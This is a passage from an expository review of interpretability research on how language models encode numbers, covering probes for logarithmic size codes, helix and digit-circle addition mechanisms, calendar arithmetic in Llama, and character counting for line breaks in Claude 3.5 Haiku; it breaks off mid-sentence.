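Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, controlled for length in this way. They gave three models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and for each problem drew a random number of the same length that they did not give the model. Probes could estimate this extra number from the length of the others, but they did consistently better on the numbers in the problem, so the activations carried information about size beyond the number of digits.

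### The same number in two notations

A probe that has found a code for size should also work on notations it was not fitted to. Yuchi and colleagues' probes worked poorly on them. The probe fitted to ordinary notation accounted for 56% of the variation in log size when tested on scientific notation, and the probe fitted to scientific notation accounted for 34% when tested on ordinary notation. But a single probe fitted to both accounted for more than 99.8%.

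The last figure does not establish that the model has one code for both notations, because two separate codes could produce the same result. Suppose one activation follows log size for ordinary numbers and stays at zero for scientific notation, while another does the reverse. A probe that adds the two activations will recover log size perfectly in both notations.

Poor transfer does not show that the codes are separate either. Suppose one activation varies with log size in both notations, while a second varies with log size in ordinary notation but with the number of digits before the "×" in scientific notation. A probe fitted only to ordinary numbers may rely on both activations and then fail on scientific notation. Fitting it to both notations would make it rely on the shared activation. Yuchi and colleagues favour an explanation like this, since they say that a probe fitted to only one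 kind of data is underdetermined.

The transfer results lie between these two cases. If the codes were entirely separate, a probe for one notation should have been useless on the other. A further test could fit a probe to several notations and try it on one left out of the fitting, such as number words or Roman numerals.

### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis compares the representational geometry, the table of distances described in the first section, with the distances that a theory predicts, without fitting weights to the activations. For the pairs 1 and 10, 10 and 100, and 1 and 100, a linear scale predicts distances of 9, 90 and 99, while a logarithmic scale predicts 1, 1 and 2.

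| Pair | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale (base 10) | Difference in number of digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 100 | 99 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 and 90 | 80 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 90 and 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 |

The first three pairs can't separate a logarithmic code for size from a code for the length of the numeral, because the predictions are identical. The last two pairs can, because 10 is far from 90 and 90 is close to 100 on a logarithmic scale, while in a code for length 10 is close to 90 and 90 is far from 100.

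Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, placed each in five short sentences and averaged the activations. This gave 325 pairwise distances at each layer. Cacioli ranked these distances and correlated the ranks with those that each theory predicts. The distances are not independent, because they come from only 26 numbers, so Cacioli shuffled the numbers 10,000 times to estimate how often such a correlation would arise by chance.

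At the layers of Llama-3-8B where the pattern was clearest, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one. The logarithmic scale also did better at all 16 layers in the main test (the later half of the network), in both Llama and a version of Mistral-7B. The same was true for durations and physical distances, and for numbers in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, that Cacioli added later. The number of digits had a separate effect, but it explained only 8 to 15% of the variation in the distances, compared with 55 to 63% for log size.

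Cacioli connects this to the statistics of text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number *n* was roughly proportional to *n*^−0.77, so small numbers were much more common than large ones. Neuroscientists have argued that a system with limited capacity should make finer distinctions among the values that occur most often. For a distribution like this one, that leads to a roughly logarithmic code. A language model might arrive at a scale like the brain's for this reason. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody changed the distribution of numbers in the training text to see whether the scale would change too.

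### Logarithmic or linear?

Zhu and colleagues' result was already compatible with a logarithmic scale, because they also fitted their probes to log₂ *x*. The word "linearly" in their title means that a weighted sum of activations can recover log size, and they found that more complex probes did no better. Cacioli, however, says that they concluded the code is linear and that the new results reconcile their finding with those of researchers who found a logarithmic code.

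But methods differ, as AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) show in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They projected the activations for groups of numbers near successive powers of ten onto a single line. Their index estimates the ratio of each gap between successive groups to the gap before it, which is 1 for a logarithmic scale and 10 for a linear one.

AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the line in two ways. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the values of the numbers. On that line the index was 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B, 0.83 for Llama-2-7B, 1.05 for Mistral-7B and 1.33 for a small version of Llama 3.2. Partial least squares looks for a direction in which the activations vary with the values of the numbers. On that line the index for Mistral-7B was about 15, although the estimate was very uncertain and came from a different layer.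 They conclude that a method that uses the values can hide the model's own spacing.

A state can represent numbers on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. Suppose a hypothetical state has two activations, *x*/100 and 10 log₁₀ *x*. For 1, 10 and 100, the first activation is 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the second is 0, 10 and 20. Because the second varies much more, the distances between states are nearly logarithmic: almost exactly 10 between 1 and 10, 10 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 1 and 100. But a probe or a later layer could still recover *x* exactly by multiplying the first activation by 100.

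Whether the code is logarithmic or linear therefore depends on which differences in the activations count. Representational similarity analysis gives most weight to the largest differences. The differences that matter for content are those the rest of the network responds to, and none of these methods identifies them. Cacioli adds that the analysis can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressed scales, a limitation that Nieder and colleagues also faced with number neurons.

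### What the models answer

The models compared numbers in different notations less accurately than one would expect if they used a code for size. Yuchi and colleagues fitted another linear probe to the activations at the end of each question to predict which number was larger. It was right 93.5 to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the models answered the question themselves after seeing one worked example, they were right only 50 to 70% of the time, although they made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose activations the researchers could not examine, scored 94%.

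The activations at the end of the question also contained information about how much larger one number was than the other. A probe for log₂(*a*/*b*) was more accurate on close pairs than subtracting separate estimates of the two sizes, which was no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. The activations might include a separate vehicle for the relation between the numbers, like a neuron whose firing rate is the difference between two other rates.

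Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the size of numbers than their answers show. But the comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from 8,000 examples, while the models were given one. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, and switched when the researchers swapped the example's numbers. All the models did better with more examples, and training them on the same 8,000 questions raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Much of the original gap between the probe and the models' answers may therefore have come from the models' unfamiliarity with the task.

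The researchers then trained the models to reduce the comparison probe's errors as well as their own. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, with six of the seven models improving and one getting slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal knowledge causes better answers. But the extra training rewarded activations that revealed which number was larger, which was also the answer the models were learning to give. Rewarding accurate information about the size of each number instead did not improve the answers, perhaps because that information was already so accurate. The researchers say their probes show what information the models represent, not whether the models use it, because they did not change the activations while a model was answering.

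In Cacioli's study, the models compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated that Llama can reliably tell two numbers apart if they differ by about 20%. This is within the human range of 10 to 25%, but the margin of error runs from 4 to 36%. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio, and its estimated threshold was 53%. Qwen's results resembled Llama's. All three models had logarithmic geometry, so the geometry alone does not explain how a model compares numbers.

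Mistral was also right only half the time when it compared ordinary numerals, because it chose by position. Cacioli attributes this to a failure to use the size information, but both Mistral and Llama compared numerals almost perfectly in another of Cacioli's experiments. The failure probably depended on how the question was asked, so it is weak evidence that Mistral could not use the information.

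### Pushing the activations

To test whether size information affects the answers, Cacioli added a vector to the activations along the direction found by the size probe, and did the same with ten random directions as a control. The first attempt used comparisons between numerals, which were so easy for the models that their answers had little room to change. The results that follow come from an exploratory repeat with expressions like "three dozen".

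At layer 5 of Llama, pushing along the size direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as pushing in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The paper gives the average change at layer 23 as 0.1 points in a table and 1.1 in the text, but only 1.1 fits the ratio. For Mistral, the ratio was 2.9 at an early layer and 2.3 at a late one, so the evidence for a contrast between early and late layers comes mainly from Llama.

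Cacioli concludes that the best-organised states are not the ones the model uses for comparison. The evidence for this is weak, because the direction came from the probe, which had 4,096 weights fitted to only 26 numbers. Many directions would have fitted those numbers perfectly, and a late layer might use one of the others. Cacioli checked that the direction in which the activations varied most also followed log size, but this doesn't show that later layers respond to it. The late layers might also use size in a way that a push along a straight line wouldn't affect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if removing information from a model doesn't change its behaviour, the model may have other copies of the information or another route to the answer.

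Zhu and colleagues had more success in the middle of the network. They found the direction that predicted the answer to an addition problem, and pushed Mistral-7B's activations along it in six consecutive layers while the model was producing the answer. When they pushed layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger number than before in 73% of cases, far more often than in the control, where the push did not follow this direction. In one case it answered 12,515 instead of 6,455. Changing fewer layers worked less well, possibly because later layers can undo the change. This is another reason to be cautious about a null result from a single late layer.

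The 73% counts any increase as a success, however small. In a graded code, doubling the push should double the change in log size. If the answers did this, the experiment would show that the network uses the scale, not just that it has a direction for "larger".

Another of their experiments separates what a probe can read from what the model uses. Mistral-7B receives each digit as a separate token, and a probe at the last digit of 5678 can recover the approximate size of the whole number. The researchers ran the model on 9999 + 1234, saved its activations at the last digit of 9999, and substituted them for those at the 8 in 5678 + 1234, at layer 8. If the addition used the whole number that the probe had found there, the model should have answered 11,233. It answered 6,913, which is 5679 + 1234, as if only the last digit of 5678 had changed.

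Zhu and colleagues infer that the encoded value at most token positions is memorised but not used. Cacioli cites this inference to support the claim about late layers, but it applies to positions in the text, not to layers.

### Decoding from brains

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about brain scans. They fit a classifier to patterns of activity and test whether it can predict what a person was seeing or doing. *Canonical template tracking* states the common view that decoding above chance informs researchers about the content of brain representations. *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms* (Vilarroya, 2013) had already listed assumptions that researchers still needed to justify, including the idea that a decoded pattern corresponds to a representation.

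Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false and that decodability is a poor guide to content, although they think a better version of the dictum is possible.

A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, because later processing cannot add information about the scene. To address this familiar problem, many neuroscientists use only linear decoders, the usual test of whether information is in a usable format.

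In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) accept this test as a reasonable approximation in many cases. But they note that many computations in neurons and most steps between layers of a language model are non-linear.

The reply has a more specific basis in language models, because the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, begins by computing weighted sums of the activations. Yuchi and colleagues point out that it could extract a number's size this way. If a linear probe works on new numbers, the size is therefore probably available to the next layer, but the model may not use it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with 5678, a linear probe could read the size at the last digit, but the addition did not use it.

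### Size or numerals?

A state could contain the digits of a numeral without representing its size, and a linear probe might still predict the size from it. Suppose a state contains only the length of a whole number and its first digit, and the numbers are spread evenly within each length. A weighted sum that adds a fixed amount for each length and each first digit can then predict the size with a median error of just under 5%. If the state also contains the second digit, the median error falls to between 2 and 3%. The probe that Yuchi and colleagues fitted to their synthetic questions is about as accurate as this, so its accuracy does not rule out that the state contains only digits and does not represent size.

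The distances between states provide a better test. The numerals 199 and 200 differ in every digit, while 200 and 900 differ in only one. A code that lists digits would therefore place 200 closer to 900 than to 199, and a code for size would do the reverse. Cacioli's results favour a code for size, but most of the 26 numbers had one non-zero digit followed by zeros, so few pairs could separate the two codes in this way. A linear probe can also miss digits that are present. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes could not read the first digit of a model's answer, but probes designed to detect a circular code could.

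Length is also a plausible confound. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated their analysis with random strings of letters that matched the numbers in length. In Mistral-7B and Pythia, the strings fell in order along a line almost as reliably as the numbers did, although the line captured less of the variation in their activations. Zhu and colleagues found that in the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10, its predictions were close to the true values. The first layer therefore seems to encode mostly the numeral's length, and layer 10 carries information beyond length.

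The models' activations for durations and distances look less like codes for size. Cacioli found that activations were less similar for the same duration in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, than for different durations in the same unit. The models also compared durations and distances no better than chance, though the questions mixed units and so required conversion. Cacioli had planned to repeat the tests with a single unit if this problem arose, but did not.

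One of Cacioli's results on numbers is more encouraging than the paper suggests. The size direction at layer 5 came from numerals written in digits, but pushing along it also changed answers about expressions such as "three dozen", which would be unexpected if the direction mattered only for digits. However, the effect was small, and Cacioli never measured the geometry of number words.

A more decisive experiment would fit a size direction to numbers written in digits and use it to change the activations for a number word. If the model's state for "five hundred" represents size, moving it to where 800 should be should make the model rank the number above 700, whether 700 appears in digits, words or scientific notation, and give a larger answer when asked to double it. Moving the state twice as far should double the effect on a logarithmic scale. If the intervention changed the answers in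 only one notation, or changed which digits the model printed without affecting its comparisons, the state would be better described as representing the numeral rather than its size.

Even a success would not show whether the state represents a number or an amount, such as a distance. As Yuchi and colleagues note, 5 miles is longer than 50 metres although 5 is less than 50. An experimenter could separate the two by changing the number and asking about the distance, and by changing the unit while keeping the number the same. A state that represents the number 5 should be the same for 5 miles and 5 metres, while a state that represents a distance should be the same for 5 kilometres and 5,000 metres.

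## Addition on circles and helices

On a scale that only rises, such as the logarithmic one in the previous section, numbers far apart in size are far apart in the code. Language models also appear to place numbers on circles, where which numbers are close depends on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 11 is closer to 1 than to 8.

A number *n* sits on a circle of period T at an angle of 360 × *n*/T degrees from a fixed starting point. A network can store this position as two activations, the cosine and the sine of the angle. Numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a position, so the circle encodes only the remainder when *n* is divided by T, which is the last digit if T is 10.

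Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models combine several circles with a straight line. In their formula, the activations for *n* are weighted sums of nine terms:

*n*, and cos(2π*n*/T) and sin(2π*n*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here 2π is a full turn. A line and one circle together make a helix, which winds round like a spring as *n* increases. The version with four circles is called a generalised helix.

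A model with this code could add numbers by adding their angles. To add 27 and 35, for example, it could start with the circle with T = 10, where 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. The angles add to 432, which is 72 after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 97.2 and 126, which add to 223.2, the position of 62. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the angles on the larger circle already include the units.

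The circles disagree about which numbers are similar. The table gives the angle between the members of three pairs.

| Pair | Difference in size | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 and 16 | 1 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 3.6° |
| 15 and 25 | 10 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 36° |
| 2 and 98 | 96 | 0° | 72° | 144° | 14.4° |

By Maley's definition, none of these circles is an analogue representation of size, because position on a circle does not keep increasing as *n* increases. But the larger circles are graded codes for remainders, as long as we count 9 and 0 as neighbours.

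Adding angles takes more than adding activations. The standard identities are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

so the network has to multiply activations, or do something equivalent. If it only added the coordinates of the two points, the result would point halfway between them. For 27 and 35 on the circle with T = 10, halfway is 216 degrees, the position of 6. Doubling that angle gives 432 degrees, and so the right answer again. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention small networks that do something like this, which researchers call the "Pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "Clock" algorithm of rotating one angle by another.

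### Reading the answer off several circles

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues first found the Clock algorithm in a small network that learned addition with remainders. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got the other 70% right. Its output layer compared the position of the sum with the position of every candidate answer.

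On a single circle, this comparison is delicate. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that the network has to find the peak of a fairly flat curve, and that several circles turning at different speeds make the peak easier to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a network scores each candidate *c* for a sum *s* by adding up, over the four circles,

cos(2π(*s* − *c*)/T)

For a sum of 62, the correct answer scores 4, the maximum. On the largest circle alone, 62 would score 1 and 63 would score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. With all four circles, 63 scores only 1.12, mainly because 62 is even and 63 is odd. But 52 and 72 score 3.81, because they match 62 on every circle except the largest. A network that worked like this would therefore tend to be wrong by 10 rather than by 1. It could not distinguish 62 from 162 without the linear term or a larger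 circle.

### The helix in three models

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. To look for circles, they used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each period. GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they added 361, so the result depends on the choice of numbers. They also included a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

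To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they changed its activations. In a problem such as 40 + 35, they would replace the activations at 40 with the fitted helix's values for 27, and measure how much this raised the model's score for 62, the sum of 27 and 35.

| Replacement for the activations | Rise in the score at the best layer |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own activations for the new number | 8.34 |
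| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| Nine-term polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix therefore keeps about 86% of the effect of the full 4,096-value activations. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the remaining 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

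The line contributed little, but size may still matter, because the circle with T = 100 already gives every number below 100 its own position and places numbers of similar size close together. For other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, the nine directions of greatest variation worked better than the helix, so the activations evidently contain something else that these tasks use.

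In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so they did not show that the model uses the identities above. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama, which suggests that Llama uses other methods too.

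When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The scoring example predicts this pattern. Forgetting to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to ten or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such problems were not significantly more common among these errors. They suspect that the errors arise in reading the answer from the helix. They also suggest that a model might use circles because adding along a straight line is too sensitive to small imprecisions. When they fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's activations and added numbers along it, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 came out right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself, because small imprecisions moved the result to a neighbouring number.

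### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue for a slightly different code, with a separate circle for each digit. Its units circle is the same as the helix's circle with T = 10. But its tens circle puts 20 and 29 at the same position, since both have the tens digit 2, and puts 29 and 30 36 degrees apart. On the helix's circle with T = 100, 29 and 30 almost coincide. The two codes also differ in how addition would work. A network that added 27 and 35 on each digit circle separately would get 52 unless another process carried the 1.

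Levy and Geva fitted circular probes to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using numbers up to 2,000. On numbers not used for fitting, the probes recovered every base-10 digit in about 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, and a probe that put the whole number on one circle was correct less than 1% of the time.

Llama's errors also fit a code for digits better than a code for size. When it added seven numbers at a time, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that relied on size should also find 121 and 171 easier to compare than 121 and 122, because they are further apart. But when Llama compared numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time for the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds.

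To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva moved a number's position to the opposite side of one circle while the model was answering problems such as 375 + 0. This should change the corresponding digit by 5, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance. It came close about half the time. Levy and Geva suggest that most answers were not exact because the model may have other copies of the number, or may already have moved some of the information elsewhere.

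One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's checks favours the circle with T = 100 over a tens-digit circle. They fitted the T = 100 circle without any numbers ending in 3, and found that GPT-J's activations for 93 fell between those for 89 and 95. On a tens-digit circle, 93 should have coincided with 95. But GPT-J is not one of the two models Levy and Geva studied, and a model could have both codes. Additions too long to fit on one circle require a carry. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues that traces off-by-one errors in long additions to noise in an internal carry signal.

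### How far a repeating pattern goes

Evidence for circles often starts with the embeddings, the activations that a model assigns to a token before its first layer. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe based on sines and cosines to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. In most of the models they tried, the probe almost perfectly identified numbers it had not been fitted to. Probes for a linear, logarithmic or binary code did worse. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which got only 0.05% of addition problems wrong although its embeddings hardly follow the sinusoidal pattern. A model can add well without circles in its embeddings, though it might still build them in later layers.

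A repeating pattern by itself is weak evidence, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution*. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, though nobody would say that such a list represents remainders.

To find out what can be inferred from the peaks, they trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could identify a number's remainder after division by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and 78 on another recent design. On an older type, the LSTM, it did no better than chance, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer. A peak shows that numbers with different last digits have different average positions, but numbers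 that share a last digit may still be so scattered that the groups overlap.

Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping how often each number appeared overall. A transformer trained on this text still had the peaks, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. So the peaks can come from how often each number appears alone, while an orderly code for remainders requires the model to learn from the contexts in which numbers occur.

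### Six months after August

Months and weekdays repeat, so a circle with a period of 12 or 7 would suit them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in Llama and Mistral. If each month takes up 30 degrees, August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months is a turn of 180 degrees, which ends at 60 degrees, the position of February. A model could answer calendar questions by this rotation. GPT-2 also has the circles but cannot answer the questions, so there was already reason to doubt that Llama and Mistral answer them this way.

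Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It does not appear to find the answer by rotating around the circle of months.

The researchers first found which directions in the activations carry the answer, fitting them separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The inputs combine in layer 18, at the last position in the text. A probe for the circle of weekdays or months worked at the position where the model reads the word, but did not work reliably at the last position until layers 22 to 25. The researchers then moved activations between tasks. When they put activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours,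 such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. When they put activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, and the name of a month never became more likely.

These swaps are good evidence because the researchers had not fitted the directions to work across tasks. The swaps also distinguish sums that lead to the same month. Activations from questions with sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March, produced different numbers, even though 3 and 15 would be the same point on a circle of 12 months. Occasionally the model answered 114 instead of 14, as expected if it relied on circles where numbers 100 apart coincide.

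Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer's block reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Probes fitted to ordinary sums could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but the steering worked with circles enlarged to ten times their natural size. For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The study covers one model and does not explain how the model gets from 14 to February.

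The model does this addition using circles other than the circle of months, even though that circle carries information about the month in an orderly format and the question is about the month. The circle of months may well do something else in the model, such as helping to choose the word "February" in the later layers, but its shape was a poor guide to how the model would calculate.

### Two paths to 95

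Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at about 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, so this method is also prone to errors of 10.

This split resembles the helix, which has a large circle or a line for rough size and small circles for the last digit. But the exact path includes components that respond to particular pairs of last digits. One responds to a 6 and a 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, much like a memorised fact that 6 and 9 make 15. The same component is active when the model predicts the year of a journal volume from the volume's number. When researchers replaced it with the component for two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

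When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1, so its explanation does not reveal the mechanism it used. Anthropic cautions that its method for tracing the model's computation captures only a fraction of it, even for short prompts.

A lookup table and a rotation can give the same answers, but only the rotation depends on the order of the digits around the circle. If the digits were scrambled and the table's entries reassigned to match, the table would still give the same answers. An experimenter could tell the two apart by moving a state to a point halfway between 6 and 7. A rotation should then give a sum that is also halfway between two neighbouring digits, while a table should return the entry for 6 or the entry for 7.

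The neurons in Llama have features of both a lookup table and a rotating dial. In questions about the time, one neuron with period 5 multiplies two inputs. One input responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The neuron therefore responds to six hours after 15:00, like an entry in a table. But its output is an arrow on the circle with T = 5, and the arrows from all the neurons with that period add up to one that points at the sum. It may therefore be too simple to describe the mechanism as either a table or a dial.

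### From the computation to the content

If a process turns the states for 27 and 35 into the state for 62, and does the same for other sums, it behaves as we would expect if the states represent numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* treats the addition circuit in Llama as a reason to expect the model to handle new sums, as long as that circuit continues to control the answers. One might go further and argue that the states must represent those numbers, since otherwise the process would match arithmetic only by coincidence.

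The process alone cannot establish this. If we multiply every remainder on the circle with T = 10 by 3 and keep the last digit, the state we had read as 7 now stands for 1, 5 still stands for 5, and 2 stands for 6. The rotation that took 7 and 5 to 2 now gives 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. This works for every pair, because 3*a* + 3*b* = 3(*a* + *b*), and multiplying by 7 or 9 works as well. The same rotation therefore fits four assignments of content. Requiring neighbouring states to have neighbouring contents, as in Shea's organised families, leaves two of them, the original and the one that runs the digits backwards. To exclude the reversed assignment, we have to look at the model's inputs and outputs. The state we read as 7 occurs when the model reads 27, not 23, and it contributes to printing 62, not 68.

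These connections don't settle whether the state represents a size, a remainder or a string of digits. A string is the least likely for the states in Llama's layer 18, because the word "August" contains no digits but produces the same kind of state as the numeral 8, and that state can lead to either "14" or "February". Levy and Geva likewise found signs that their probes work on numbers written as words.

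A last digit is harder to distinguish from a remainder after division by 10, because the two are the same for every positive whole number. Negative numbers could separate them, since −3 ends in 3 but has a remainder of 7, which is three places back from zero on the circle. If a model put −3 at the position of 7 and used that position in additions, the remainder would better describe the content.

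When the correct answer is 62, GPT-J is more likely to answer 52 or 72 than 63, which a code for size alone would not predict. Feucht and colleagues also switched off the two neurons in Llama that separate odd sums from even ones, and probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The model kept the sum's rough size but lost its parity. It seems reasonable to say that the state on each circle represents a remainder and that only the combination represents the number, much as no single cell in a peaked code identifies how many dots are in view.

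In a small version of Llama 3, Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers, 0, 4, 977 and 999, whose embeddings their probe misread. They adjusted those embeddings to fit the pattern of the others, and the error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is close to the experiment Harding proposed, in which correcting a suspected misrepresentation should improve the output. The test was small, and most of the errors remained.

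Other wrong answers occur even though the model represents the sum correctly. Llama often fails when it has to go round the calendar more than once, as when asked which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations from such failed questions into an ordinary addition problem, the model produced the correct sum (30 for the October question) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the state in layer 18 was right, and the model went wrong in converting the sum to a month, such as 30 to June.

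## Counting the characters in a line of text

The addition problems in the previous section had their numbers in the prompt, but language models also track quantities that are not stated in the text. Many emails and court rulings have lines of limited width, and predicting where such a line will end requires something like a running count of its characters. Suppose the limit is 80 characters and a line already has 71. A space and a ten-letter word would bring it to 82, so the line has to break before the word. A person can see that there is no room, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, which does not include the number of characters in each token.

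In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to breaks in the right places at every width. Barez and colleagues mention that, around 2015, researchers found single neurons that tracked line length in recurrent networks, an older design. In Haiku, the count involves many components, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced it from the first layer almost to the last.

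In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, lines are limited to 50 characters. The last line has 42 characters so far, and the next word is the name of the element with atomic number 13. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should break the line. If the prompt gives the atomic number as 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

### From token lengths to a running count

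The counting begins in the first layer, where five attention heads do much of it. Attention heads are components that gather information from earlier positions in the text. For the first few tokens of a line, each of the five attends only to the last line break. It then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, until the line break is out of range. The amount of attention on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens ago the line began.

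The heads count each token as about four characters, which is close to the average. For example, a head might attend only to the line break for the first 4 tokens of a line and then have a range of 8 tokens. At the start of the line, it pushes the estimate towards 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the line break is out of range, it pushes the estimate towards (4 + 8) × 4 = 48. It also adjusts the estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Other heads have different ranges, and adding their outputs gives a much better estimate than any one head's. The five heads together account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

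Evidence suggests that the model represents characters rather than tokens, even though its estimate starts from the number of tokens. The model adjusts the estimate for token length, which would make a count of tokens less accurate. Training also favours counting characters, because the line limit applies to characters. A direct test would replace short tokens with long ones while keeping the number of tokens the same.

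### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a curve that winds through about six dimensions, which contain 95% of the variation between them. From some angles the curve looks like a helix. Researchers call such a curve a manifold, a word that also covers surfaces. A linear probe fitted after the second layer accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count, even though the averages do not lie along a straight line.

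A curve that keeps turning is a compromise between placing 150 counts along a straight line and giving each count its own dimension. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, so on a straight line the state for 150 would have to be far larger than the state for 1. The network repeatedly rescales its activations, which would squeeze the large states together. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but use 150 dimensions. On the curve, the states can all be about the same size while neighbours remain distinguishable.

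Packing a curve into few dimensions has a side effect, which a circle can illustrate. Suppose a state stores an angle using five suitably scaled activations: a constant, the cosine and sine of the angle, and the cosine and sine of twice the angle. The similarity of two states whose angles differ by θ is then

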